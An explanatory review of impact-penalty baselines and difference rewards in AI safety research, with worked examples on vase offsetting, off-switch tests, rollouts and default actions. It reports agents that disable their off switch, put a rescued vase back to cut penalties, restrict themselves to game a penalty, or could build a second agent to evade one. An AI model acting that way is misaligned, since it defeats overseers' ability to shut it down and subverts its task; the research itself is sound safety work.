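Their own method uses the starting state as evidence of what people want. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for some time, and looks for the preferences that make the observed state most likely. The agent then pursues a combination of these preferences and its task reward. Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to interfere in changing environments because it relies on the starting state. It didn't interfere in the train test, because it inferred that Alice wanted the train intact but didn't care where on the track it was. The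 result is encouraging, though the method's designers had told the agent how the room worked and which features to consider, including whether the train was broken.

The inference can also miss things that a starting-state penalty would protect. In another room, the vase was far from any route that Alice was likely to take, so its survival revealed little about her preferences. The agent that inferred her preferences broke the vase, while the agent penalised for any departure from the starting state walked around it. When the researchers didn't tell the first agent where Alice had started, it considered more of the routes she might have taken and avoided the vase too. Shah and colleagues give the larger example of oxygen in the atmosphere. This method wouldn't infer that people want it there, because they didn't put it there.

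### When the case holds

The argument is strongest when people have used a place for a long time, could easily have changed it and still want it as they left it. It is weaker in a place that nobody has yet arranged. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a messy room, whose state gives a robot no reason to clean it.

Even a well-arranged environment may need upkeep. In a variant of the train test, the train stopped unless someone replaced its battery, and the agent was rewarded only for reaching a door. Both the starting-state penalty and relative reachability counted using a battery as a side effect, and the agents with these penalties let the train stop, while the agent that inferred Alice's preferences kept it running.

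A starting-state penalty is also safer when little else changes while the agent works, as when a robot shelves books overnight in a locked library. In such cases, the starting state and the inaction baseline are nearly the same, so the main advantage of using the starting state is that the designer doesn't have to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing.

The two baselines differ most when something changes without the agent causing it, and some of those changes are bad. If a pipe starts leaking in the library, a starting-state penalty gives the robot a reason to stop the leak, while an inaction baseline doesn't. But the starting-state penalty could also make the robot stop a reader from borrowing a book. Replying to a commenter on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) said that a baseline is meant to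 represent what happens by default, not what should happen. A designer who wants the robot to stop leaks should therefore put that in its task.

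## Is removing the agent the same as the inaction baseline?

Removing the corridor robot from the whole day, instead of from a single decision, is a default action that comes close to reproducing the inaction baseline. No ordinary default action for the robot reproduces the starting state.

Let h be everything that happened in the corridor from nine o'clock on, and let h⁰ be what would have happened if the robot had done nothing all day. The robot's difference reward for the day is

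Dᵢ = G(h) − G(h⁰)

and its impact penalty for the day, with the inaction baseline, is

β · Σₜ d(sₜ; sₜ⁰)

where sₜ and sₜ⁰ are the states of the two histories at step t. The two formulas share the same h⁰ on two conditions. The null action that removes the robot must have the same effect as a noop, and everyone else must behave the same way with the robot as without it. Neither literature states this match, but it follows from the definitions.

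The formulas use h⁰ differently, though. The difference reward scores each history as a whole and subtracts one score from the other. The impact penalty compares the two histories at every step and adds up the differences, so it can penalize the robot many times for a single lasting change.

### Idle, absent or never deployed

"Doing nothing" could mean that the robot is present but idle, that it is physically absent, or that the firm never deployed it. In an invented example, the robot starts the morning blocking the kitchen doorway, and twelve people come for coffee. The robot drives off after a while, and eight of them get in. If it had stayed idle, nobody would have got in. If it had been absent and nothing else had changed, all twelve would have. If the firm had never deployed it, nine would have, because the firm would have kept its old porter, whose trolley blocks the door for part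 of the morning.

| Counterfactual | People who get in | Absolute gap | Truncated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present but idle | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Physically absent | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Never deployed | 9 | 1 | 1 |

With an idle baseline, an absolute gap gives the robot a penalty of 8 for getting out of people's way. A truncated gap gives it no penalty, but would also give it none if it had stayed in the doorway all morning. Only a baseline of physical absence penalizes the robot for all four people its body kept out. Under a difference reward that gives a point per person, the robot would receive 8, −4 or −1, and in every case it would receive more by leaving the doorway sooner.

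Krakovna and colleagues build their inaction baseline from noops, so it contains an idle robot. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is harder to classify. The builders try to start the AI, but the start signal fails and it never turns on. Its hardware still exists, so the AI isn't physically absent. This baseline also differs slightly from a world in which nobody deployed an AI, because the builders expected theirs to start and will probably ask why it didn't.

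Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't see whether it is running. The box is meant to stop people from reacting to the AI's "mere existence", rather than to confine it. Any visible difference between the two worlds then comes from the AI's decisions. For a similar reason, they exclude the AI's own electricity consumption from the variables they compare, but would allow the whole county's consumption if the AI's share were too small to notice.

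The AI's existence is hard to hide once it does something useful. News that it had done anything could affect economic policy or the development of other AI systems. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that no value of the penalty weight μ would then be safe, because the AI would have to either do nothing or have a large impact.

One of their remedies changes the default by putting a person or a chatbot in the box to send a message if the AI fails to start, so that a message no longer shows that the AI is on. The baseline then contains a substitute, like the office with its porter. But an AI penalized for differing from that baseline has a reason to imitate the substitute perfectly and do nothing more. To get better work from it, the designers also have to exempt some sign of success from the penalty, such as an announcement a year later that the AI's investment advice was good.

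### A token that the partner would have taken

Tumer and Agogino give a small example of how credit changes when the default removes an agent for a whole episode. Two agents in a world of six squares move left or right for two steps. A token worth 10 lies one step to the left of agent 2 and two steps to the right of agent 1. A token worth 5 lies to the right of agent 2.

Agent 1 moves right twice. Agent 2 moves left and takes the 10 on the first step, before agent 1 can get there. Agent 2's difference reward for that step is 10, because without agent 2 the team would have collected nothing yet.

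On the second step, the team collects nothing, but in the history without agent 2, the token is still there and agent 1 takes it. Agent 2's reward for that step is 0 − 10 = −10, which brings its total to 0.

Agent 2's loss of 10 on the second step corrects its reward on the first step, which was for something the team was about to get anyway. Agent 2 did nothing on the second step to deserve the loss. The two rewards add up to G(h) − G(h⁰), which is 10 − 10 = 0.

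Agent 1's total is also zero, since agent 2 would have taken the token if agent 1 had been absent. The team has 10 points, but neither agent gets any credit, because the team would have scored the same with only one of them removed.

If agent 2 goes right instead, it takes the 5 and leaves the 10 for agent 1. G rises to 15 and agent 2's reward rises from 0 to 5. An agent rewarded only for the value of its own tokens would go left, since it would get 10 there and only 5 by going right.

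The default now cancels over the whole episode as well as over one decision. As long as agent 1's moves stay the same, G(h⁰) is 10 whatever agent 2 does on either step, so agent 2's reward ranks complete plans in the same order as G.

Tumer and Agogino then tested larger teams, with 40 agents on a 20-by-20 grid for 20 steps and 100 agents on a 32-by-32 grid for 32 steps. Each square held at most one token, worth up to one point, and the first agent to arrive removed it. The most valuable tokens were in one corner, with another group near the centre, where the agents started.

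Agents that earned the value of their own tokens crowded into the corner and did worse than agents moving at random. Agents that all received G did slightly better but learned slowly. With the null clamp, the team of 40 did very well, and with the average clamp it was almost optimal. In the team of 100, the average clamp was clearly better than the null clamp. When Tumer and Agogino enlarged the team and scaled the grid and the time in proportion, performance fell quickly with G but not much with either clamp. Both clamps also did well when the tokens formed a ridge along one side or lay in random clusters.

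The null clamp removes an agent from start to finish. The average clamp would ideally replace the agent's route with an average of every route it could have taken, but four possible moves at each of ten steps give more than a million routes. At each step, Tumer and Agogino instead spread the agent over the four squares it could have moved to from its actual position.

This default changes with the agent's position in the grid, so the agent's earlier moves can change the subtracted term. The proof that the default cancels therefore no longer covers the whole episode. The near-optimal results suggest that this did little harm in these grids.

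### Removing a language model from a team

Researchers still use removal to train teams of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, one model, the Thinker, writes reasoning about a maths problem. Another, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. The method removes the Thinker by having the Solver answer from the problem alone.

A correct answer earns one point, so the Thinker's basic credit is 1 if the Solver is right only with the Thinker's help, −1 if the Solver is right only without it, and 0 if the Thinker makes no difference. The training program then rescales these credits.

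The method removes a message and has the Solver write a new answer without it. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to grade, so the Solver's reward combines the team's result with the result the Solver gets alone.

Idleness and absence can differ even for a language model, which can't block a doorway. The paper describes the method as either removing the message or blanking it. A Solver given a blank where the reasoning normally goes might do worse than one given only the problem. The Thinker could then receive credit just for filling the blank.

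The method raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward in all four models tested with one training algorithm. Across all the test sets, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. But each figure comes from a single run, and the comparisons don't adjust for the extra computation the method needs. With another training algorithm, one model scored lower on MATH500 with removal (84.4%) than with the shared reward (87.0%).

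The researchers also removed the Thinker after training. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested, so the Solvers had learned to make some use of its messages.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* uses a narrower counterfactual. Its method, CREDIT, replays the whole process of acquiring information, passing it on and using it, once with an agent's query and once without. In the second replay, the agent stays in the team but doesn't make the query, so it is closer to idle than absent.

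### Rescuing the vase and breaking it again

An impact penalty with the inaction baseline can make an agent undo its own useful work. Krakovna and colleagues show this in the Vase environment, a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent receives 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving.

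The designer wants the agent to take the vase off the belt and then stay put. An agent with no impact penalty did this almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. But the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an agent with an impact penalty continues to be penalized after the rescue because the vase is intact. It can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting, and it still keeps the 50 points.

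This simplified calculation isn't in the paper. Let c be the penalty, including its weight β, for each step on which the vase's condition differs from the baseline. Suppose the agent rescues the vase on the first step. If it leaves the vase off the belt, it incurs the penalty twenty times, so its total is 50 − 20c. If it puts the vase back straight away, it incurs the penalty four times before the vase breaks and matches the baseline, so its total is 50 − 4c.

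| Penalty per step | Do nothing | Rescue the vase | Rescue it and put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | **46** |
| 5 | 0 | −50 | **30** |
| 15 | **0** | −250 | −10 |

Putting the vase back always saves 16c, so no positive penalty weight β makes leaving it safe the best choice. If β is small, the agent rescues the vase and then breaks it by putting it back. If β is large, the agent never rescues the vase, so it still breaks.

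A single penalty at the end of the episode would also give the agent a reason to put the vase back, but doing so would reduce the penalty by c instead of 16c. Repetition matters more when offsetting takes effort. If c were 1 and the agent lost 3 points for putting the vase back, it would do so to avoid the repeated penalty but not to avoid a single one.

Whether offsetting occurred in the experiment depended on how the deviation measure treated gains and whether it discounted states that take longer to reach. These are the results with the inaction baseline:

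| Deviation measure | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Offsetting | No offsetting |
| Relative reachability, truncated | Offsetting | No offsetting |
| Relative reachability, absolute | Offsetting | Offsetting |
| Attainable utility, truncated | Offsetting some of the time | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, absolute | Offsetting | Not tested |

An agent that has rescued the vase can still put it back and let it break. The undiscounted, truncated version of relative reachability therefore counts no loss, and there is no penalty to offset. The discounted version counts a small loss because breaking the vase would take a few steps. A version that uses the absolute difference also counts a gain, because the agent can now reach states with an intact vase. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to convergence problems, meaning that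 the learned values may not have settled.

All the penalties worked well with both the starting-state baseline, in which the vase is intact, and the stepwise inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, an agent is penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, in the same step as it earns the 50 points, so putting the vase back doesn't reduce the penalty.

Changing the task reward would help too. Suppose the agent earned 2.5 points for each step on which the vase was safely off the belt, which adds up to the same 50 points over 20 steps. It would then give up 2.5 points a step to save c if it put the vase back, so it would leave the vase off the belt as long as c was below 2.5.

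Offsetting isn't always bad, since a robot that closes a door after going through it also undoes its own effect. In the Vase environment, however, the agent undoes the effect that the task is meant to achieve.

A difference reward with the same h⁰ doesn't have this problem if G values the vase itself. If an intact vase is worth 50 at the end of the episode, the agent earns 50 by leaving the vase safe and nothing by letting it break, because G(h⁰) is 0.

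### When doing nothing means being switched off

In the off-switch test, the inaction baseline is an agent that has been switched off. A truncated gap doesn't count whatever the real agent gains by staying on, and the agent disabled the switch under both truncated attainable utility and truncated relative reachability.

Under the unreachability penalty, as under the absolute measures, the agent did not disable the switch, with or without discounting. This is probably because an agent that disables the switch can no longer reach the baseline state, in which the agent is off. With the starting-state baseline, the agent did not disable the switch under any of the penalties. Krakovna and colleagues think this is probably because disabling it is irreversible.

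No version of the inaction baseline passed all four tests (Sushi, Vase, Box and off-switch). With undiscounted, truncated relative reachability, the agent passed the first three but disabled the switch. With the absolute version of that measure, it left the switch alone but broke the vase. With undiscounted unreachability, it passed every test except Box. Krakovna and colleagues have no off-switch results for the stepwise baseline, because their way of calculating it assumes a deterministic environment and the off-switch environment isn't deterministic.

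Physical absence would make the problem worse, because relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on what the agent could do from the baseline state, and an absent agent can't do anything. A truncated penalty, which counts only losses, would always be zero, while an absolute penalty would count all of the agent's abilities as impact. These measures need a baseline in which the agent is idle but able to act. Armstrong and Levinstein compare facts about the world, such as air pressure and stock prices, instead of the AI's abilities, so they can use a baseline in which the AI is never turned on.

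### Paying to have fewer choices

Measuring an agent's abilities may also give it a reason to limit them, as Stuart Armstrong argues in a 2020 blog post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. The environment can exploit such an agent by taking reward from it and giving it nothing of value in return.

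In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its impact penalty is an absolute attainable utility measure with one extra goal, a red button that the robot has no interest in pressing. In both the starting state and the inaction baseline, the robot stands seven squares from the red button. If it is now n squares away, the penalty is

p · |γ⁷ − γⁿ|

where p is the value of the red button and γ is the discount factor. On its way to the blue button, the robot passes within three squares of the red one. With p = 100 and γ = 0.9, values chosen for illustration, the red button is worth 47.8 from seven squares away and 72.9 from three. The robot therefore pays a penalty of 25.1 for being able to reach the red button sooner.

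Now suppose the robot can stop itself from moving south, towards the red button, for the next four turns. Reaching the button would then take seven turns, four of waiting and three of moving, so the penalty falls to zero. The robot would give up a little reward for this restriction even though it was never going to move south.

The restriction has to be the right length. If the robot blocked itself for 30 turns, the red button would be worth only 3.1, and the penalty would rise to 44.7.

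Armstrong's example depends on the absolute gap. If the robot in the baseline keeps all its moves, a restriction can only reduce what the real robot can attain relative to the baseline. The restriction can therefore shrink a gain, which an absolute gap penalises, but not a loss. With a truncated gap, the robot would incur no penalty for passing close to the red button, so it would have no reason to restrict itself.

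One commenter agreed that several baselines could produce this behaviour but thought it might sometimes be useful. An agent might give up some of its general abilities and gain power only in the narrow way its task requires, which is what the designers of these penalties want.

In another reply, a commenter questioned whether the agent was inconsistent. Agents that maximise an ordinary reward, which depends only on the state of the world, usually have no reason to restrict themselves. Armstrong's robot has a reason because the description of the world leaves out the restriction. If the state recorded whether the robot could move south, the robot would just prefer some states to others. The commenter still saw a problem, since designers don't want an agent's reward to depend on whether it has blocked its own moves.

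In a follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong concluded that the problem comes from penalties that calculate the best the agent could do with its available actions, not from the way some penalties reset their baseline at each step. A penalty that counted only changed objects in the corridor would avoid the problem, and so would a difference reward whose G counted only the tokens the team collected.

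He also accepted that describing the restriction as part of the state solves the problem only in theory. A robot that can't delete "south" from its list of moves might still wedge itself behind a door for four turns and reduce its penalty by the same amount.

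## What changes when a fixed action replaces only the latest step?

With the inaction baseline, an agent is penalized at every step for the same change until the change is gone, so it puts a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. The stepwise inaction baseline prevents these repeated penalties by replacing only the agent's latest action and keeping its earlier ones.

A difference reward can make the same comparison. Let s be the state before the agent moves, a its action and T(s, a) the state that follows. If G scores that state, the difference reward for the step is

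D = G(T(s, a)) − G(T(s, c))

and the stepwise impact penalty is

β · d(T(s, a); T(s, ∅))

where ∅ is the noop. The two formulas compare the same pair of states if the default action c is the noop. Neither literature states this match, but it follows from the definitions. Over a single step, it also matters less how the designer treats other people. When everyone moves at the same moment, nobody can react to the robot within the step, so a clerk does the same thing in both terms whether the designer holds her behaviour fixed or simulates it.

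### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline as part of a method called attainable utility preservation. Their example is a factory robot whose designers gave it a slightly wrong reward function. The designers can correct the function later, but that won't help if the robot has already broken a machine needed for the correct task. The robot should therefore remain able to pursue many different goals. The designers don't have to know which goal is right, because breaking a machine makes all the goals that depend on it harder to achieve.

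The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent never collects these rewards and uses them only to measure its impact:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent could expect under the i-th auxiliary function if it took action a now and then did as well as possible by that function. The agent's total reward is

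R(s, a) − β · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, worth 10 and 20 after a noop but 8 and 23 after the agent pushes a crate. The penalty is 2 + 3 = 5 and the scale is 30. With β at 0.67, the default in the paper, the push costs the agent 0.11 points.

Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Ending the episode has the largest penalty because the agent can then collect no auxiliary reward, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent loses β. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode in most of the tests, so an agent with β above 1 never went to the goal.

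Turner and colleagues interpret the stepwise inaction baseline as assuming that processes respond to the agent's actions by continually rearranging the world to suit people. If a robot moves a chair and the people in the room settle around its new position, the next comparison starts from the rearranged room.

The experiments tested the choices one at a time in five gridworlds. In each, the agent had to avoid one thing: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

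| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Truncated gap | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No look ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

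The full method combines the stepwise baseline, an absolute gap and a model that looks several steps ahead. The absolute gap is meant to discourage the agent from avoiding its off switch, because a truncated gap ignores what the agent gains by avoiding shutdown.

The results support this combination of choices more than they support attainable utility as a measure, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the same baseline and an absolute gap. The tests were small worlds built to expose these failures. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. A single random auxiliary function was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects.

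*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three remaining limits of the method: the agent needs the best attainable value for every auxiliary function, the designer has no principled way to choose β, and there is no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still uses the baseline, for two of the reasons that Turner and colleagues gave: it doesn't penalize the agent repeatedly for one action, and it doesn't penalize the agent for not acting.

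### Right at each step, wrong over the day

The default still cancels out of a difference reward within a single step. But at the next step, the subtracted term starts from a state that the agent's earlier action helped produce.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, the corridor robot makes two moves, and the default for each is to stay put. It first parks in either an alcove or the kitchen doorway. Either choice gives the team 5 points, compared with 4 if the robot stays where it was. On its second move, the robot stays put or drives on. If it parked in the alcove, the team gets 6 points either way. If it parked in the doorway, the team gets 5 points if it drives on and none if it stays, because nobody can then get into the kitchen.

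| Plan | Team's total | First difference reward | Second difference reward | Robot's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcove, then either move | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doorway, then drive on | 10 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

At each step, the difference reward ranks the robot's options correctly. Once the robot is in the doorway, for example, driving on earns both the team and the robot 5 points more than staying. But a robot that adds up its rewards over both steps chooses the doorway, which loses the team a point. It does this because blocking the door makes the later default worse, so the robot then earns credit for unblocking it.

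The designer can avoid this by subtracting the default from the long-run return at each decision, as COMA does, instead of using the one-step difference as a reward. On the first move, the robot then compares 11 with 10, with the same number subtracted from both. Removing the robot from the whole episode also avoids the problem, as it did with the tokens.

An impact penalty with the stepwise baseline depends on earlier actions in the same way, and this dependence determines whether the agent repairs damage. Suppose the robot tips over a plant and stands it up again on the next step, while nothing else in the corridor changes. Let V be 1 if the plant is upright and 0 if it isn't. On the first step, doing nothing would have left V at 1, so the gap is a loss of 1. On the second, doing nothing would have left V at 0, so the gap is a gain of 1.

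| Gap | Total if the robot leaves the plant | Total if it stands the plant up again |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1 | 0 |
| Truncated | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute | 1 | 2 |

With the inaction baseline and either an absolute or a truncated gap, the robot's total penalty over a ten-step episode would be 10 if it left the plant as it was and 1 if it made the repair. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive to make the repair. With a truncated gap, the robot is indifferent, so it won't make the repair if doing so takes any time. With an absolute gap, the repair incurs a second penalty.

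With an absolute gap, the same calculation protects the rescued vase, because putting it back would incur a second penalty. The penalty does not distinguish the plant from the vase, because in both cases the agent is undoing something it did.

A signed gap would reward the repair. When nothing moves by itself, the noop leaves each state as it was, so the signed gaps over an episode add up to

V(s₀) − V(sₙ)

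which depends only on the first and last states. The absolute gaps add up to at least the size of that net change, so in a static world the agent can't do lasting damage for free. In a world that moves, it can.

### Effects that arrive later

Suppose the agent takes a vase from a shelf and puts it on a moving belt, and the vase falls off the end two steps later. A penalty for broken vases is zero when the agent acts, since the vase is intact both on the belt and on the shelf. The penalty stays zero when the vase falls, since the vase would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing in that step.

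Measuring abilities instead of broken objects doesn't necessarily help. While the vase is on the belt, the agent could still take it off, so it has lost very little ability. Turner and colleagues describe the same gap using an off switch. If one auxiliary function gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is running, then with their discount factor of 0.996, running forever is worth 250 points. An agent that lets itself be shut down loses nearly all of them. Yet disabling the switch at the first opportunity incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waits one step can still disable it on the next.

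**Inaction rollouts** extend the comparison into the future. The agent's model simulates a series of noops, first from the state that followed the action and then from the state that would have followed a noop. The vase breaks in the first simulation and stays on its shelf in the second, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt. In the off-switch world, the agent is still running at the end of one simulation and has shut down in the other.

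Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single moment, the ninth time step. Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses anything that happens later, and use a weighted sum over the whole rollout:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the state s, and each later state follows from one more noop. If V is 1 for an intact vase and the vase breaks after n noops, the loss is γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, the loss is 0.81 for a vase that breaks after two steps and 0.28 for one that breaks after twelve. A comparison nine steps ahead gives a loss of 1 for the vase that breaks after two steps and 0 for the other.

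A single comparison can also miss harm that has already ended. If a badly parked trolley blocks the kitchen from the second to the fifth step, until a porter moves it, the corridor looks normal by the ninth. The weighted sum again gives a loss of 0.28.

Summing values over a rollout before applying the deviation measure can let a later gain cancel an earlier loss. The blog post *(In)action rollouts* describes a stricter version that measures the gap between the rollouts at every step and adds up the results. It also notes that a rollout can follow any default policy, and that the agent could still escape the penalty by building a second agent that keeps the measured values equal only while the first might be following the rollout.

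Rollouts require a model of what happens after a noop. The version of Turner and colleagues' agent that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test for this reason. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises another problem, which rollouts make worse. In a chaotic environment, even an ordinary movement leads to a future that differs from inaction in many details, and a longer rollout gives those differences more time to grow. The agent then does nothing if β is large, but a β small enough to let it move may make the penalty too weak to prevent real damage.

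### Paying in advance removes the reason to repair

With a rollout, an agent is penalized for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion. After that, preventing the effect does not reduce the penalty. Krakovna, posting as Vika, argued in 2020 that this trade-off is built into the stepwise baseline, because the feature that stops the agent from undoing its task also stops it from cleaning up effects it has already set in motion.

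Her main example is a car on a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The agent has to accelerate to get anywhere, and after that a noop keeps the car moving at the same speed. Suppose hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of 10. The rollout predicts the collision as soon as the agent accelerates, so the agent receives the penalty then. At the light, driving on is the noop and adds no further penalty.

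| Behaviour | Penalty for accelerating | Penalty at the light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop, truncated gap | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop, absolute gap | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Stopping also delays the reward for arriving, so the agent runs the light with either gap. With the inaction baseline, the car never leaves and the pedestrian crosses safely. The agent is then penalized only if it hits someone, so it has a reason to stop.

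Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on what the effect was for, and no baseline contains that information. Vika contrasts the vase, whose survival is the point of the task, with a front door that the agent opens to go to the shop. The open door is only a means of getting there, and strangers could walk in. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, wind blows through the open door and knocks over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for that vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that an agent should undo the changes it needed only as a means and leave alone the changes that the task was meant to bring about.

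Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline, allowing offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the effects that matter. The vase agent, for example, would earn points for every step on which the vase is safe. She argues that designers can't list everything an agent should avoid but can reasonably be expected to describe what it should achieve.

If they can't write such a reward, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. A rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to break it. Any damage the agent hasn't yet repaired also becomes part of the baseline, which is why she would still use rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode.

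Restarting the baseline after each reward works only if rewards are rare, and Vika limits the suggestion to tasks with sparse rewards. A delivery robot that earns a point per parcel would restart its baseline with every delivery, so in a busy hour it would be close to using the stepwise baseline again.

The stepwise baseline is also more practical for standard reinforcement learning because it can be calculated from the previous state alone, while the inaction baseline also requires the time since the start. Vika proposed either drawing one state at random from the inaction rollout or applying a single penalty at the start that compares the agent's whole plan with inaction. A commenter objected that a penalty depending on the entire policy wouldn't make standard methods any easier to apply. Vika agreed with the aim and suggested simulating both the agent's policy and the inaction policy for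 a random number of steps, though this requires a complete model of the environment.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections to relying on the task reward:

- States in which the task is complete can have side effects of their own. A reward large enough to stop the agent from putting the vase back may also be large enough to make it ignore them.
- Many tasks have no moment of completion. An agent that earns reward bit by bit, such as one that keeps a floor clean, has no clear set of finished states to reward.
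- An agent that keeps earning after it finishes has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

The first objection applies to any penalty that competes with a task reward, so it isn't specific to Vika's proposal. The second seems harder to answer, because the designer has no finished state to reward and no rare event at which to restart the baseline. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting unsolved and call for a new baseline.

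### A noop on a winding road

In the red-light example, doing nothing became dangerous because of the agent's earlier actions, but in other settings it is dangerous at every moment. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash that would have followed from doing nothing would have spilled it anyway.

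The paper doesn't give the example numbers, but doing so reveals a further problem. Let V be how many of the car, the passenger and the cup of coffee are still intact. V is three after careful driving, two after careless driving and zero after the crash.

| Default | Gap | Penalty for careful driving | Penalty for spilling the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | Truncated | 0 | 0 |
| Noop | Absolute | 3 | 2 |
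| Follow the road | Either | 0 | 1 |

When the default is a noop and the penalty uses the absolute gap, the agent earns more by spilling the coffee, because a car with spilled coffee is slightly more like the wreck that the noop would cause. If β is large enough, the agent does best by letting go of the wheel, which incurs no penalty. A difference reward with the same default would be 3 for careful driving and 2 for careless driving, so the agent would keep the coffee in the cup.

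Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always avoid the crash. Lindner and colleagues point out that if a human driver hands over a moving car, the ordinary inaction baseline also starts with the car already moving.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but warn that it is hard to define in a way that doesn't depend on the task. Even for driving, the designer would have to specify the car's speed, its lane and its choice at each junction, and make it stop for the pedestrian at the red light. A default that handles all of that is already a competent driving policy, and it would be no use to a robot that holds a patient's artery closed, where the safe default might be to keep holding. Lindner and colleagues consider a policy based on expert knowledge possible, but slow to design and not always feasible.

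Overman and Bayati allow for such differences by having the designer name a baseline action for each state. The baseline can be a noop, the action with the lowest score on some known measure of harm, or the action whose scores vary least across a group of automated overseers. Their penalty has the same form as that of Turner and colleagues, but uses the overseers' scores in place of attainable values. They prove that above some penalty weight, the agent always takes the baseline action. Their guarantee against harm depends on that action being safe, and a noop is unsafe on the winding road.

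In the comments on Vika's post, a reader proposed comparing both driving on and braking with the current state, since driving on would kill someone, which is a bigger change than slowing down. Turner liked this baseline but thought it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown, because the agent is running now and being switched off would count as a large change. He suggested training a "dumber" policy and using its behaviour as the default, so that the comparison reflects what normally happens. That would keep the car on the road, but if the dumber policy also spills coffee on every bend, the agent would still not be penalised for spilling it. A default based on what people expect the agent to do would need information from those people as well as from the agent.

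### A default drawn from the agent's own experience

Huang's 2026 method, SAFE ("self-evolving default action from experiences"), also builds its default from behaviour, but for a difference reward. It draws one of the agent's stored actions at random and subtracts the predicted long-run return that action would have given the team, so it avoids the doorway problem.

Huang tested it on simulated cars that drive close together and have to avoid oncoming vehicles. Each agent can steer up to 45 degrees either way. With two controlled cars and one obstacle, the collision rate was 2.9%, compared with 4.8% for the best of five other methods. With seven cars and two obstacles, the rates were 9.1% and 29.3%.

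We can learn little about the default from most of that comparison, because the other methods had to choose among five coarse commands, such as changing lane or slowing down, in a task that calls for fine steering. Huang also cautions that the other methods never settled on a working policy in any test with more than two cars.

A second experiment is more informative, although it covers only the three-car test. Huang kept the continuous steering and changed how credit was assigned. One version used a fixed default of zero, which steers straight ahead and is the closest action to a noop in this task. Another used the average of 32 stored actions. Only the single stored action led to good performance, and it also beat averaging the predicted returns for 30 to 100 stored actions.

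The size of this advantage is hard to explain. Huang's proof that the default adds no bias would also hold for a fixed default. The proof is meant to cover deterministic policy gradients, where the agent follows the slope of the predicted return with respect to its own action. A term that doesn't contain the action has no effect on that slope. The advantage may come from implementation details, or from chance, since each experiment had only three runs.

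The stored actions followed the agents' habits. Early in training, two of the three cars mostly steered nearly straight. After 100,000 episodes, they had learned to turn left around the obstacles, and their defaults had shifted left too. This is harmless for a difference reward because the default cancels out.

With the same default, the impact penalty for a side effect would shrink as the agent caused it more often. Suppose the driver on the winding road has spilled the coffee on nine bends out of ten, and the default comes from its record. With a truncated gap, the average penalty is 0.1 for another spill and zero for careful driving. With an absolute gap, the average penalty for a spill is still 0.1, but careful driving gets 0.9 because it is now the unusual behaviour.

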